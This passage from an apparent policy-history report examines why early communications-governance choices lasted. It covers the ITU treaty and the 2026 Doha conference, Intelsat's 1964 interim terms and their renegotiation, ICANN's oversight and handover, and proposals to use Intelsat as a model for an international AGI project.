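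Some members argued that most operators rely on the regulations to avoid accounting rates, since the treaty permits special arrangements. If so, the provision for special arrangements is now the most useful part of the treaty. Others said that governments could repeal the accounting-rate provisions and let any remaining users rely on regional agreements. An individual contributor named Hill reviewed the 2012 text line by line and listed the whole appendix on accounting as obsolete, but wanted to keep nearly all of the appendix on charges for calls to and from ships.

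The group listed four possible steps but could not agree on any of them: stop discussing the regulations, pause discussion until there was consensus, appoint another group, or call a new treaty conference to revise, streamline or abolish the regulations.

Governments that consider the treaty useless have good reason not to repeal it, since repeal needs a treaty conference that could also write new rules for the internet. The obsolete treaty does them little harm, and new rules might do more. Governments that want new rules need to keep the treaty alive because it is their best legal basis for calling a conference. Both sides therefore prefer the present text to what they might get if the other side prevailed.

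#### The Doha conference of 2026

The ITU's members took up the question again in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, at their plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years and is the union's highest authority. The RCC, the regional communications body for the former Soviet states, reported that Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian operators MegaFon and Rostelecom had joined it in January in submitting proposals on revision and a new treaty conference (RCC, 2026). In its statement in the experts' report, the RCC suggested holding the conference alongside an ITU standards assembly in 2028, and argued that governments with no interest in the treaty should not prevent the others from improving it.

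CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that African states filed their own amendment to Resolution 146 two days before the opening. Other proposals would have ended the review. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed new negotiations and pointed to the 2012 split.

The Doha conference's decision on Resolution 146 is not yet public. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how delegates resolved the rival proposals, and only authorised users can read the decisions in the provisional Final Acts. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts.

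The main priorities reported in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) range from submarine cables to AI standards and the Moon, but do not include a new treaty conference. The ITU would probably have announced one, so a further round of review, or a pause, is more likely than a renegotiation. The announcement does not show which of the two delegates chose.

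The elections in Doha also suggest this. Russia failed to regain the seats on the ITU's Council and Radio Regulations Board that it had lost in 2022, according to ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026), and it cannot try again until 2030. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, concludes that the United States has broadly won the argument over the ITU's role in governing the internet. She is a former American official who worked on that policy, and she was writing a week before the conference ended. However, Russia's defeats had much to do with its invasion of Ukraine, and the African amendment shows that interest in Resolution 146 does not depend on Russia.

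### The five questions

#### The payment system

1. **What alternatives were open?** In 1865 governments mostly combined the practices of existing regional telegraph unions, and no rival method came close to adoption. The postal system showed from 1874 that each side could simply keep what it collected. Telephone monopolies could have copied it, but those that received the most calls would have lost by it.

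2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** The Paris conference took eleven weeks, and payments of this kind lasted about 135 years. Counting from the first regional union in 1850, the choice took 15 years and the ratio is 9 to 1. The halved accounting rate for telephone calls is younger than the telegraph system and grew by practice, so it has no clear founding date.

3. **What reinforced it?** Monopolies profited from high rates and controlled the committees that recommended the methods. Neither end could change a rate alone. Governments with more incoming than outgoing calls came to depend on the income, and American rules stopped competing companies from breaking ranks.

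4. **What reopened it?** Competition in a few large countries made the payments unequal and bypass profitable. The FCC then forced the pace, and the WTO agreement gave companies other ways to deliver calls. No deadline or treaty conference played a part.

5. **What survived?** Companies still pay one another to complete international calls, but mostly at prices they negotiate commercially. Accounting rates remain in some regions and in parts of the maritime service, and some governments still set minimum prices or taxes on incoming calls. The FCC dropped its old rules on uniform rates and proportional traffic for nearly every country in 2012.

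#### The treaty

1. **What alternatives were open?** In Melbourne, governments could have applied the rules to all providers, and several wanted to. They could also have left the separate telegraph and telephone regulations in place.

2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** Governments decided in 1982 to write a new text and finished it in 1988, and it has lasted 38 years. The ratio is about 6 to 1. For the 2012 version, six years of preparation have produced 14 years of partial acceptance.

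3. **What reinforced it?** Very little did. Operators built almost nothing around the text, and its exception for special arrangements let them ignore the rest at no cost. It has lasted because repeal requires a conference that its critics do not want.

4. **What reopened it?** The growth of the internet and the spread of competition made the 1988 text look out of date, and members had scheduled a review. Dubai in 2012 was a real reopening, but it ended in two texts. The reviews since then have reopened the question every four years without changing either.

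5. **What survived?** Both texts did, together with the procedure for reviewing them. Most of the practice that the 1988 text described has gone. A count of treaties in force would record this one as a success lasting almost four decades, when for most international calls it has ceased to determine who pays whom.

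## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

In 1964 governments set up an organisation, Intelsat, to own communication satellites, rather than only writing rules for them. Its first terms strongly favoured the United States, and its members replaced them within nine years because the founding agreement required new negotiations. In 2001 they turned Intelsat into a private company. Some researchers now propose its early form as a model for an international project to build advanced AI.

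### Why the United States wanted partners

AT&T, which carried nearly all American international calls, told the FCC in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. It favoured medium-altitude satellites. These move across the sky, so a system needs many of them, as well as expensive ground stations to track them. Most overseas calls were between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries.

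The U.S. government wanted a global satellite system partly for political and military reasons. Two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He accepted a report recommending a moon landing and a global satellite system. Officials hoped the system would win over developing countries, according to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). The State Department wanted the government to lead negotiations with foreign states, which AT&T had traditionally handled for itself. The Defense Department preferred geostationary satellites because forces in the field could use simpler, more portable ground stations with them.

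The government got its geostationary system, although AT&T's design was closer to being ready. This supports Wasserman's argument in *Satellite communications* (1979) that conflict among governments and companies decided which satellite technology they developed.

The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it needed other governments' cooperation to use them. Every international link needs a ground station at the other end, which a foreign government had to build or let someone else build. In August 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that would set up a global system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half its shares and the public the other half, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

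American officials decided within a month to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. They thought the Soviet Union might cause delays at the United Nations, and they wanted votes weighted by use, which most developing countries would have opposed. The European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted unfavorable terms at first in return for a promise of new terms later.

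### The interim agreements of 1964

UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints the two agreements of 20 August 1964. One bound governments. The other bound the ministries or companies that each government chose to invest on its behalf, such as Comsat for the United States. Together they fixed four things:

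- Ownership. The investors jointly owned the satellites and their control facilities, in proportion to what each paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million. Ground stations stayed outside the shared system.
- Votes. Each investor's vote on the governing committee equalled its share of the cost, called its quota. Negotiators had set the quotas from estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic routes, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.
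- Management. Comsat ran the system under the committee's policies.
- Renegotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to consider a permanent organisation with its own international staff. The United States then had three months to call a conference. Governments aimed to have new terms in force by 1970, but until then the interim ones would continue without a time limit.

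#### Who could outvote whom

The annex lists quotas for nineteen countries. Later members could together receive at most 17 per cent, and the original quotas would shrink in proportion. The American quota of 61.0 per cent could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61.0 × 0.83).

| Members | Quota in 1964 (%) | Quota after the largest possible dilution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
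| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Later members | 0 | 17.0 |

MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1 per cent at the start and never less than 50.5. These figures are inconsistent, because 60.1 × 0.83 is 49.9. The first is probably 61.0 with two digits swapped. Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could always win with 50.6 per cent, but with 49.9 it could lose if everyone else opposed it. The United States could not meet alone, because a quorum needed other members with at least 8.5 points between them.

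Fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at first the United States also needed some European support. If the committee did not decide within sixty days, the requirement for some decisions about the first satellites fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then proceed with those three countries alone, so Europe could delay the first global system but not stop it.

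European influence was likely to weaken as Intelsat grew. Later members could together hold up to 17 points, enough to give the United States the extra 12.5 it needed without any European votes. This gave the Europeans another reason to want the promised renegotiation.

### The renegotiation of 1969 to 1971

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. It achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing but about two years after the target in the interim agreement. The committee delivered its report on permanent arrangements in December 1968, and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, both on time. Delegates failed to agree that year or at a second conference early in 1970. Japan and Australia then offered a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft, and governments approved the text in May 1971. It took effect on 12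 February 1973, three years after the target.

The definitive agreements limited any member of the new board to 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). An important decision could pass in two ways. The first required the support of at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, so a member with 40 per cent could block it. The second required the support of all the board members except three, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed at least three allies on the board to be certain of blocking a decision.

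Comsat also lost its permanent place as manager. It received a contract for six more years, ending in February 1979, and a director general appointed by the board was to take over supervision by the end of 1976.

Finally, the treaty gave members a procedure for building satellites outside Intelsat. A country planning a domestic system had to consult the board about technical compatibility. For international public services such as telephony, it had to consult an assembly in which every state had one vote, and to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. Specialised services needed only the technical check. In every case Intelsat could only make recommendations, within six months.

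Much of the first design remained. Each member's investment and votes still depended on its use of the system, telephone companies and ministries still invested on behalf of their governments, and the headquarters stayed in Washington. The preamble of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) repeated the aim of a single global system. The treaty also required Intelsat to charge every customer the same price for the same type of use, which mattered a great deal once competitors appeared.

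### How much the renegotiation clause did

The renegotiation clause set the timetable and moved the decision to a conference of governments, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputed parts of the text. Under the interim terms, no change could pass the committee against American votes. The clause also made the parties prepare. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers* includes an American paper from October 1967, more than a year before the report was due, that starts from the duty to renegotiate.

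But the clause could not force the United States to concede anything. If the conference had failed, the interim terms, which suited the Americans, would have continued. Europe had little power to threaten them. France and Germany did not launch their first communications satellite, Symphonie, until 1974, and then on an American rocket. Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979. In 1969 the Europeans had the prospect of becoming a rival, along with ground stations and traffic that Intelsat needed.

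American willingness to concede explains more of the result. The United States had already obtained what it most wanted from the interim period, a geostationary system with global coverage. Comsat kept its role as manager for six more years, and the treaty protected members' investments. In 1970 the FCC opened the American domestic satellite market to competition, so the United States had its own reasons to accept some separate systems.

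Without the clause, Europe would probably still have demanded new terms once it could launch its own satellites. The clause seems to have brought the change forward by several years and made it more orderly. It worked because the stronger side had expected to give up what the clause required.

### Regional systems, private rivals and fibre

The interim agreement aimed for a single global system but did not forbid others. American control of launches was a stronger barrier, and the United States used it to discourage rivals. Europe became less dependent on American launches once it had its own rocket, Ariane. Seventeen European telephone administrations set up Eutelsat in 1977, and it began service in the early 1980s. According to *The Great Satellite Shootout* (Cowhey and Aronson, 1985), Intelsat assessed whether Eutelsat would harm it economically and found no serious harm, apparently because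 the Europeans had said that they would use no satellites at all if they could not have their own. By 1985 Intelsat had approved five separate regional arrangements.

Competition on the Atlantic was more dangerous to Intelsat, since about two-thirds of its circuits served that region. In March 1983 a small American company called Orion asked the FCC for permission to launch a transatlantic satellite for large companies' internal communications. Orion described this as a specialised service, which would have exempted it from the test of economic harm. Intelsat answered that any service sold commercially was a public service, and that office switchboards could easily pass calls from a private satellite link into the telephone network. Intelsat's consultants estimated that losing its monopoly would raise its costs by 15 to 36 per cent. Intelsat's assembly voted unanimously against Orion's plan,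 but in 1984 President Reagan allowed private competition.

Uniform pricing made Intelsat vulnerable to rivals on its busy routes. Suppose a circuit costs $20 to provide on a busy route and $100 on a quiet one, and Intelsat sells 900 busy circuits and 100 quiet ones. The single price that covers its costs is $28. A rival that serves only the busy route can charge $24 and make a profit. If it wins half the customers there, Intelsat's single price must rise to about $35, which gives the remaining customers more reason to leave. The network had once become more attractive as it grew, but now it would become less attractive as it lost customers.

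Intelsat's critics thought the subsidy to quiet routes was poorly aimed, since many countries with little traffic were not poor. They also criticized its use of low-power satellites that needed large ground stations, when newer designs could send signals directly to small dishes at a customer's office. By early 1985 Intelsat had given up trying to stop Orion and wanted the treaty changed so that it could charge different prices for the same service.

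Fibre-optic cables took away much of Intelsat's telephone business. In 1965 transatlantic cables had 2,006 circuits and Intelsat had 240. By 1982 satellites had almost caught up, with 42,253 circuits against 44,509 on cables. The transatlantic fibre cable of 1988 could carry about as many calls as all of Intelsat's Atlantic satellites could in 1982.

Intelsat's general counsel, Wear (1995), accepted in *INTELSAT* that the organisation's original purpose had faded, writing that telecommunications was no longer a young industry that needed governments as patrons. Intelsat still had 139 member states then, but support among the richest was falling. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to win friends through satellites, and rich countries wanted lower prices on their own routes. In 1998 Intelsat moved five satellites to a new Dutch company to create a competitor. In 2000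 the US Congress passed a law that threatened Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. In July 2001 the members moved Intelsat's satellites and other assets to a private company in which they became shareholders.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match the best human experts at almost any economically valuable mental work. They argue that Intelsat shows governments can share ownership of a technology with great commercial and strategic value. Its weighted votes let the United States lead while giving allies some influence, and a small group reached an agreement in two years by leaving the hardest questions for later. They consider Intelsat one of the better designs for an international AGI project, but do not claim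 that such a project would be desirable.

MacAskill and Hadshar also list differences that could make Intelsat harder to copy. AGI would matter more to armed forces, so governments might refuse to share it. The US government controlled every American rocket in the 1960s, whereas private companies develop the leading AI systems and own most of the chips. Allies would have more bargaining power, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands supply essential parts of chip production. They suggest that this could make an agreement more attractive to the United States but slower to negotiate.

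MacAskill worked the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Only countries could vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

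This gives allies less protection than it seems to. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count towards the voting total. The United States would have 52 votes out of at most 77, or at least 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds alone. The founders' agreement would be the only check, and the draft treaty text in the appendix leaves it out. The 1964 rule was safer in this respect, because important decisions always required at least 8.5 points, and usually 12.5, beyond the largest member's own votes.

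MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. As in 1964, his treaty would be interim. Governments would have to agree definitive terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The draft has no provision for a failure to agree. The treaty would also ban members from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval, though the project could change that limit. Intelsat's members eventually escaped its terms by building other satellites and cables. The training ban would remove the equivalent option, so members of this project would depend much more on the renegotiation.

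The two situations also differ in what the parties expect. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that if the American lead in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control. MacAskill's draft tries to limit this risk by giving all founders the means to shut down the data centres and by splitting the encrypted models among them. If these measures worked, they would protect allies better than a promise to hold a conference.

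### The shareholding alternative

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to build on ordinary companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world. He calls this "basically the status quo", or a more complete version of it. Company law already exists and investors trust it, while a treaty organisation would take longer to set up and need large amounts of public money. AI companies would also probably prefer running their own projects to working as government contractors. Bostrom correctly notes that Intelsat did not prevent rival systems.

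The comparison *Open Global Investment*, which draws partly on Bostrom's views and partly on its writers' own, estimates that the shareholding model would take months to set up, while an Intelsat for AGI would take years. It also reports several objections. Governments may not respect foreign investors' property once AGI becomes important to national security. The model does not deal directly with rogue AI or misuse. The AI researcher Wei Dai objects that it would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments could add rules or higher taxes, and that the model should be judged against realistic alternatives, not an ideal one.

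Bostrom has the better case on speed, but Intelsat's history gives some reason to doubt how far shareholders would restrain a government. The US government ended Comsat's protected position even though Comsat had public shareholders. That was a change in competition policy, not a seizure of property, so it only partly tests Bostrom's argument. Shares also have no renegotiation date, so countries that could not afford to buy early would need other owners to sell, or new laws, to gain influence later.

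### The five questions

1. **What alternatives were open?** AT&T could have built a private system, and it had the more developed technology. American officials also debated public ownership, and rejected negotiations through the United Nations. A European rival was not yet realistic. In 1969 governments could have made the interim terms permanent, and the agreement required them to consider it.

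2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** The interim terms took two years to agree and lasted eight and a half, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The intergovernmental organisation lasted 37 years, or about 18 to 1. The founding choice of a jointly owned system was therefore much more durable than the voting and management rules that came with it.

3. **What reinforced it?** Each new member gave the others another country to call, and members built ground stations to suit Intelsat's satellites. Countries on quiet routes gained from uniform prices. American control of launches held back rivals, and the FCC required American telephone companies to divide their traffic between cables and satellites.

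4. **What reopened it?** A deadline in the agreement reopened the voting and management terms. Regional satellites, American competition policy and fibre then undermined the single system without another general renegotiation. The United States had the largest influence at each stage, which fits Krasner's view, but it gave up control in 1971 while it was still far ahead in technology.

5. **What survived?** The satellites and the right to use their orbital positions, which the ITU's priority rule protected, passed to the private company. SES bought that company in 2025. Governments kept a small supervisory body after 2001 to ensure that the company went on serving countries that depended on it. The treaty's system of weighted votes ended with privatisation, and the former investors became ordinary shareholders.

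## Internet names and addresses, 1998 to 2026

In 1998 the US government handed management of internet names and addresses to a new private non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The government planned to supervise ICANN for about two years, but the arrangement was renewed repeatedly and lasted almost eighteen, despite a serious attempt by other governments to end it.

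### What had to be managed

The domain name system translates names that people use, such as www.ecommerce.gov, into the numbers that computers on the internet use to reach one another. A computer looks up the name from right to left. It first contacts a root server, which returns the location of the server for .gov. The .gov server returns the location of the server for ecommerce.gov, which supplies the number.

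The root servers each hold a copy of one short file that lists every top-level domain, the last part of a name, such as .com or .fr. Whoever edits the file can add a top-level domain or, in principle, remove a country's. In 1998 there were thirteen root servers, and the American company Network Solutions ran the one that the others copied.

Internet names must be unique, because if two root files each contained a different .shop, the same address would lead different people to different sites. Some engineers started rival systems in the mid-1990s, but few users could look up the names in them, so few businesses had a reason to register there. The need for coordination favours a single root, as it favours a single distress frequency at sea, but it does not determine who should run the root.

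Two other lists had to be free of duplicates. One recorded which blocks of addresses had gone to the regional registries, which pass them on to internet providers. The other recorded protocol numbers, the codes that indicate, for example, whether data belongs to an email or a web page. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, had kept such lists since he was a graduate student, under contracts with the US Defense Department. His work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

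### Three plans, 1996 to 1998

Network Solutions had the only contract to register names in .com, .net and .org, and that contract expired in September 1998. Customers complained about the lack of competition, and companies complained that strangers were registering their trademarks as domain names.

In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 new registries with three top-level domains each. Engineers criticised the plan, and a committee that included the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization replaced it with a smaller plan. The new plan would have created seven domains, let competing companies sell names in all of them, and had a council with seats for particular groups set policy. Both governments and companies could sign the agreement, and the ITU was its depository. Critics said that engineers had dominated the committee and that business had too little say.

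The second option was direct American control. In January 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in its Green Paper that the government license five new registries. That week, Postel asked eight of the other root server operators to copy the file from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and they did. The White House made him reverse the change within days. Engineers could evidently move the root without legal permission, but they were not prepared to defy the American government for long.

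NTIA dropped the licensing plan in response to more than 650 comments on the Green Paper and chose the third option, a private non-profit corporation. *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), NTIA's White Paper, reports that only a few commenters wanted the United States to stay in charge and only a few preferred the United Nations or the ITU. NTIA concluded that neither national governments nor intergovernmental organisations should take part in managing names and addresses. Some people objected to an American headquarters, and NTIA replied that the expertise was in the United States and that any location would attract similar complaints. The second reason was weak because no other country already controlled the root.

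Postel's organisation submitted the papers for ICANN on 2 October 1998, according to Burr (1998), the NTIA official responsible. Postel died two weeks later. ICANN and the Commerce Department signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 November.

### Why a two-year arrangement lasted eighteen

NTIA hoped to end its role before 30 September 2000, which it called an "outside" date. But the date applied only if ICANN was "established and operationally stable" by then, and NTIA would decide whether it was. The White Paper was also a statement of policy without the force of law.

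The first delay had an ordinary cause. ICANN (2000) announced an extension because it had not finished taking over the work. Others followed:

| When the two sides agreed | New end date of the memorandum |
|---|---|
| November 1998 | September 2000 |
| September 2000 | September 2001 |
| September 2001 | September 2002 |
| September 2002 | September 2003 |
| September 2003 | September 2006 |
| September 2006 | September 2009 |

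In 2009 the US Department of Commerce and ICANN replaced their memorandum with an agreement that let people from other countries help review ICANN's performance. The more important instrument, a separate contract under which ICANN performed the IANA work, stayed in place. When a country wanted to change its entry in the root, ICANN checked the request, NTIA authorised it, and Network Solutions' successor VeriSign edited the file. NTIA's part was largely clerical, and ICANN performed the contract without payment, so renewing it cost the government little. The routine worked, and few people who used it daily had a reason to risk changing it.

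Registries also had investments to protect. In 1998 some commenters warned that customers who could not take their names to another registry would be locked in, and that an experiment with for-profit registries would be irreversible. NTIA thought both sides of that argument had merit and left the decision to ICANN. Meanwhile, NTIA's *Amendment 1* (1999) bound the largest registry to the American arrangement by barring ICANN from changing the agreement for .com, .net and .org without the Commerce Department's approval. In 2001 the department approved new terms under which VeriSign eventually gave up .org but gained a strong expectation of keeping .com, which it still runs.

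The American government also changed its mind about leaving. In June 2005 NTIA announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root, with no end date. Officials feared that other governments would take over if it left, and the approaching world summit added to this fear.

### The world summits of 2003 and 2005

The United Nations held the World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and others argued that no single government should supervise a resource everyone used. Governments could not settle this in Geneva, so they asked a working group for options. Most of the options it published in July 2005 included a new international council. The Americans had expected the European Union to support them, but it then called for a new model in which governments would jointly set principles for names and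 addresses.

The United States refused, and governments compromised only on the night before the Tunis meeting opened. Under the compromise, ICANN and its contract with the American government would continue. The United Nations would set up an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and other groups could discuss policy but not make binding decisions. Governments also promised "enhanced cooperation" on public policy, a phrase each side could interpret as it liked.

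US power explains the outcome better than lock-in does, because the United States held the contract and nobody could take it away. Any large group of countries could have set up a rival root, but its users would have risked being unable to reach everyone else's names.

### The handover

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of American surveillance. The disclosures did not concern the root, but they damaged trust in American stewardship of the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster progress towards ending the special American role. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its part if the internet community produced a plan with broad support that met four conditions:

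- It had to strengthen the model in which companies, engineers, governments and civil society share decisions.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of those who relied on the IANA services.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body. Other governments could therefore get the American withdrawal they had sought in 2005, but not the transfer of authority that some also wanted.

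The planning took two years, partly because ICANN's critics wanted to be able to restrain its board once the American contract ended. Under the plan, ICANN created a separate affiliate for the IANA work and signed contracts with the address registries and protocol engineers. Groups representing its users gained the power to reject its budget and remove directors. ICANN's board needs a 60 per cent majority to reject governments' consensus advice.

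Opponents in Congress worried that authoritarian governments would gain influence. The House passed the DOTCOM Act, which would have made NTIA certify the plan and wait 30 legislative days, but the Senate did not, according to Congressional Research Service's *Internet Governance and the Domain Name System* (2016). Spending laws were more effective. A clause reprinted by CircleID (2015) barred NTIA from using funds to give up its responsibility during the 2016 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2016, the day the IANA contract was due to expire.

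The handover could still have failed in that last month. NTIA could have extended the contract for up to three more years, the Congressional Research Service noted, and a House spending bill would have continued the ban. Congress left the ban out of the temporary funding law it passed in late September. Four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused on 30 September to stop the expiry, and the contract ended that night. Because the contract would end unless NTIA extended it, opponents had needed a new law or a court order to stop the handover. Earlier deadlines had slipped easily because NTIA itself wanted more time.

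#### What changed and what did not

NTIA no longer approves changes to the root. The rest of the system works much as before, with the same names, addresses and root servers. ICANN is still a California corporation under American law. VeriSign still edits the root file, but now under a contract with ICANN, and the Commerce Department still limits what VeriSign may charge for .com names.

After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working, not to impose sanctions, and no American official had the final say. Alexander, who managed the 2016 handover for the US government, argues that the handover weakened the charge that the United States controlled the internet. She adds that ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector as one of about 900 non-government members. She has a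 stake in how the handover is judged, but events in the ten years since support her view more than they support predictions of a takeover by governments.

### The 20-year review and the Doha conference

On 17 December 2025 governments completed a review of the summit's results. Their resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), reaffirms that internet governance must involve companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments. It also makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* recounts that the Forum began in 2005 with a time-limited mandate, which governments renewed in 2010 and 2015. It was another provisional arrangement that outlasted its term, because it was useful and governments had little reason to abolish a body that could not bind them.

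Governments disagreed about whether they should have their own section within the Internet Governance Forum. Developing countries complained that governments and companies in richer countries were making decisions that affected them, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital rights organisation. The compromise was a dialogue among governments in which everyone else may take part. The UN General Assembly's resolution also repeats the 2005 promise of enhanced cooperation, although a working group on how to carry it out ended in 2018 without agreed recommendations. The next high-level review is due in 2035, according to ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly's Overall Review* (2026).

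Governments that want a larger role have continued to seek one at the ITU, whose members have passed resolutions on domain names and addresses since the 1990s. Before the Doha conference of November 2026, Asian and Pacific countries and Arab states separately proposed changes to the resolution on IPv6, a newer address format that allows far more addresses than the old format's 4.3 billion. China proposed changes to the resolution on governments' role in managing domain names in non-Latin scripts. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* notes that the ITU's register does not show whether China wanted to expand or reduce that role.

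The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed any expansion of the ITU's authority over the domain name system or addresses. The society is not neutral, since it helped to organise the 1996 committee and controls the registry for .org. Still, its argument that the existing bodies already do the work well is hard to dispute on technical grounds. The stronger complaint is about who makes the decisions, which good technical performance does not resolve. CircleID reports that the ITU has not announced what delegates decided on these proposals. Such resolutions direct the ITU's own work and cannot take control of the domain name root from ICANN.

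### Two provisional arrangements compared

Intelsat's founders expected the interim terms to last about five and a half years, but they lasted eight and a half. NTIA planned 22 months of oversight but continued it for almost eighteen years, roughly ten times as long as intended.

Intelsat's members had a binding duty to hold a conference, and any government that wanted new terms could insist on it. NTIA had made no promise that other governments could enforce. Its agreements with ICANN also had end dates, so officials had to revisit them every few years. But the end dates mattered less than who had to agree to an extension, and only the Commerce Department and a contractor that depended on it had to sign.

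Legal form is only part of the explanation. By 1969 Intelsat was a working business, while ICANN in 2000 was two years old and its claim to represent internet users was disputed. If the United States had given up its oversight promptly, ICANN's board would have faced weaker checks than it did in 2016. In both cases, the United States had also obtained most of what it wanted before it conceded. In 2016 it gave up its contract with ICANN but kept names and addresses out of intergovernmental control, which had been its aim since 1998.

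### The five questions

1. **What alternatives were open?** The ITU-backed plan had signatories and a detailed design, and the US government had proposed to license registries itself. In 2005 governments seriously considered an international council. A rival root was always technically possible but never attracted enough users.

2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** It took two and a half years, from May 1996 to November 1998, and private management has lasted 28, a ratio of about 11 to 1. American oversight lasted about seven times as long as the choice had taken.

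3. **What reinforced it?** The need for unique names favoured a single root, and millions of registered names gave their owners a reason to keep it. Registries had valuable contracts with ICANN. Fear of intergovernmental control protected American oversight, as did an inexpensive routine that a few officials could renew.

4. **What reopened it?** The summit in 2005 did, without success. The Snowden disclosures loosened the constraints in 2013, but NTIA decided to act and set the terms. No rival had gained the power to force it, which counts against a simple version of Krasner's view. His account fits the terms better, since the United States ruled out the successor it disliked most.

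5. **What survived?** ICANN did, with its American home, the single root and VeriSign's hold on .com. Formal oversight of the root ended. The Forum, which governments created partly to avoid deciding about that oversight in 2005, has outlasted it and is now permanent.

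## What the five cases show about why early choices last

The five cases contain nine choices, because parts of the same arrangement often lasted for different lengths of time. Intelsat's members, for example, replaced its voting rules within nine years but kept it as an intergovernmental organisation for 37. For choices still in force, the table counts years up to 2026. The figure for the 1988 treaty is how long its text has lasted, although companies stopped relying on most of it long ago.

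| Choice | Main alternative | Years to choose | Years lasted | What reinforced it | What reopened it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast stations open to all ships (1903–06) | No agreement | 3 | 120 | Each member's stations; licences | Scheduled conference of 1912, which extended it | The duty, with no closed ship network left to forbid |
| Priority by filing date (1927–47) | Lists or plans based on need | 20 | 79 | Satellites and dishes built for existing positions | Votes of new states; paper satellites | The rule, with conditions and reserved positions added |
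| Satellite power limits (1997–2000) | Negotiation between operators | 3 | 26 | Links and software designed around them; disuse | Large constellations | The text; optional in the United States |
| Shared telephone charges (1850–65) | Each side keeps what it collects | 15 | About 135 | Monopoly profits; each partner's veto | Competition, bypass and the FCC's order | Some regional and maritime use |
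| Telecommunications treaty (1982–88) | Rules for every provider | 6 | 38 | Fear of what a new conference might write | Scheduled review, then Dubai in 2012 | Two texts, both little used |
| Intelsat's interim votes and management (1962–64) | A private American system | 2 | 8.5 | American lead in technology | Agreed renegotiation in 1969 | Nothing |
| Intelsat as an intergovernmental owner (1962–64) | A private American system | 2 | 37 | Growing network; American control of launches | Regional systems, fibre and American law | Satellites in private hands |
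| Private management of internet names (1996–98) | A plan backed by the ITU | 2.5 | 28 | Need for a single root; registry contracts | World summits of 2003 and 2005 | ICANN |
| American oversight of the root (1996–98) | An early handover | 2.5 | Almost 18 | Cheap routine; fear of other governments | Snowden's disclosures; NTIA's decision | Limits on .com prices |

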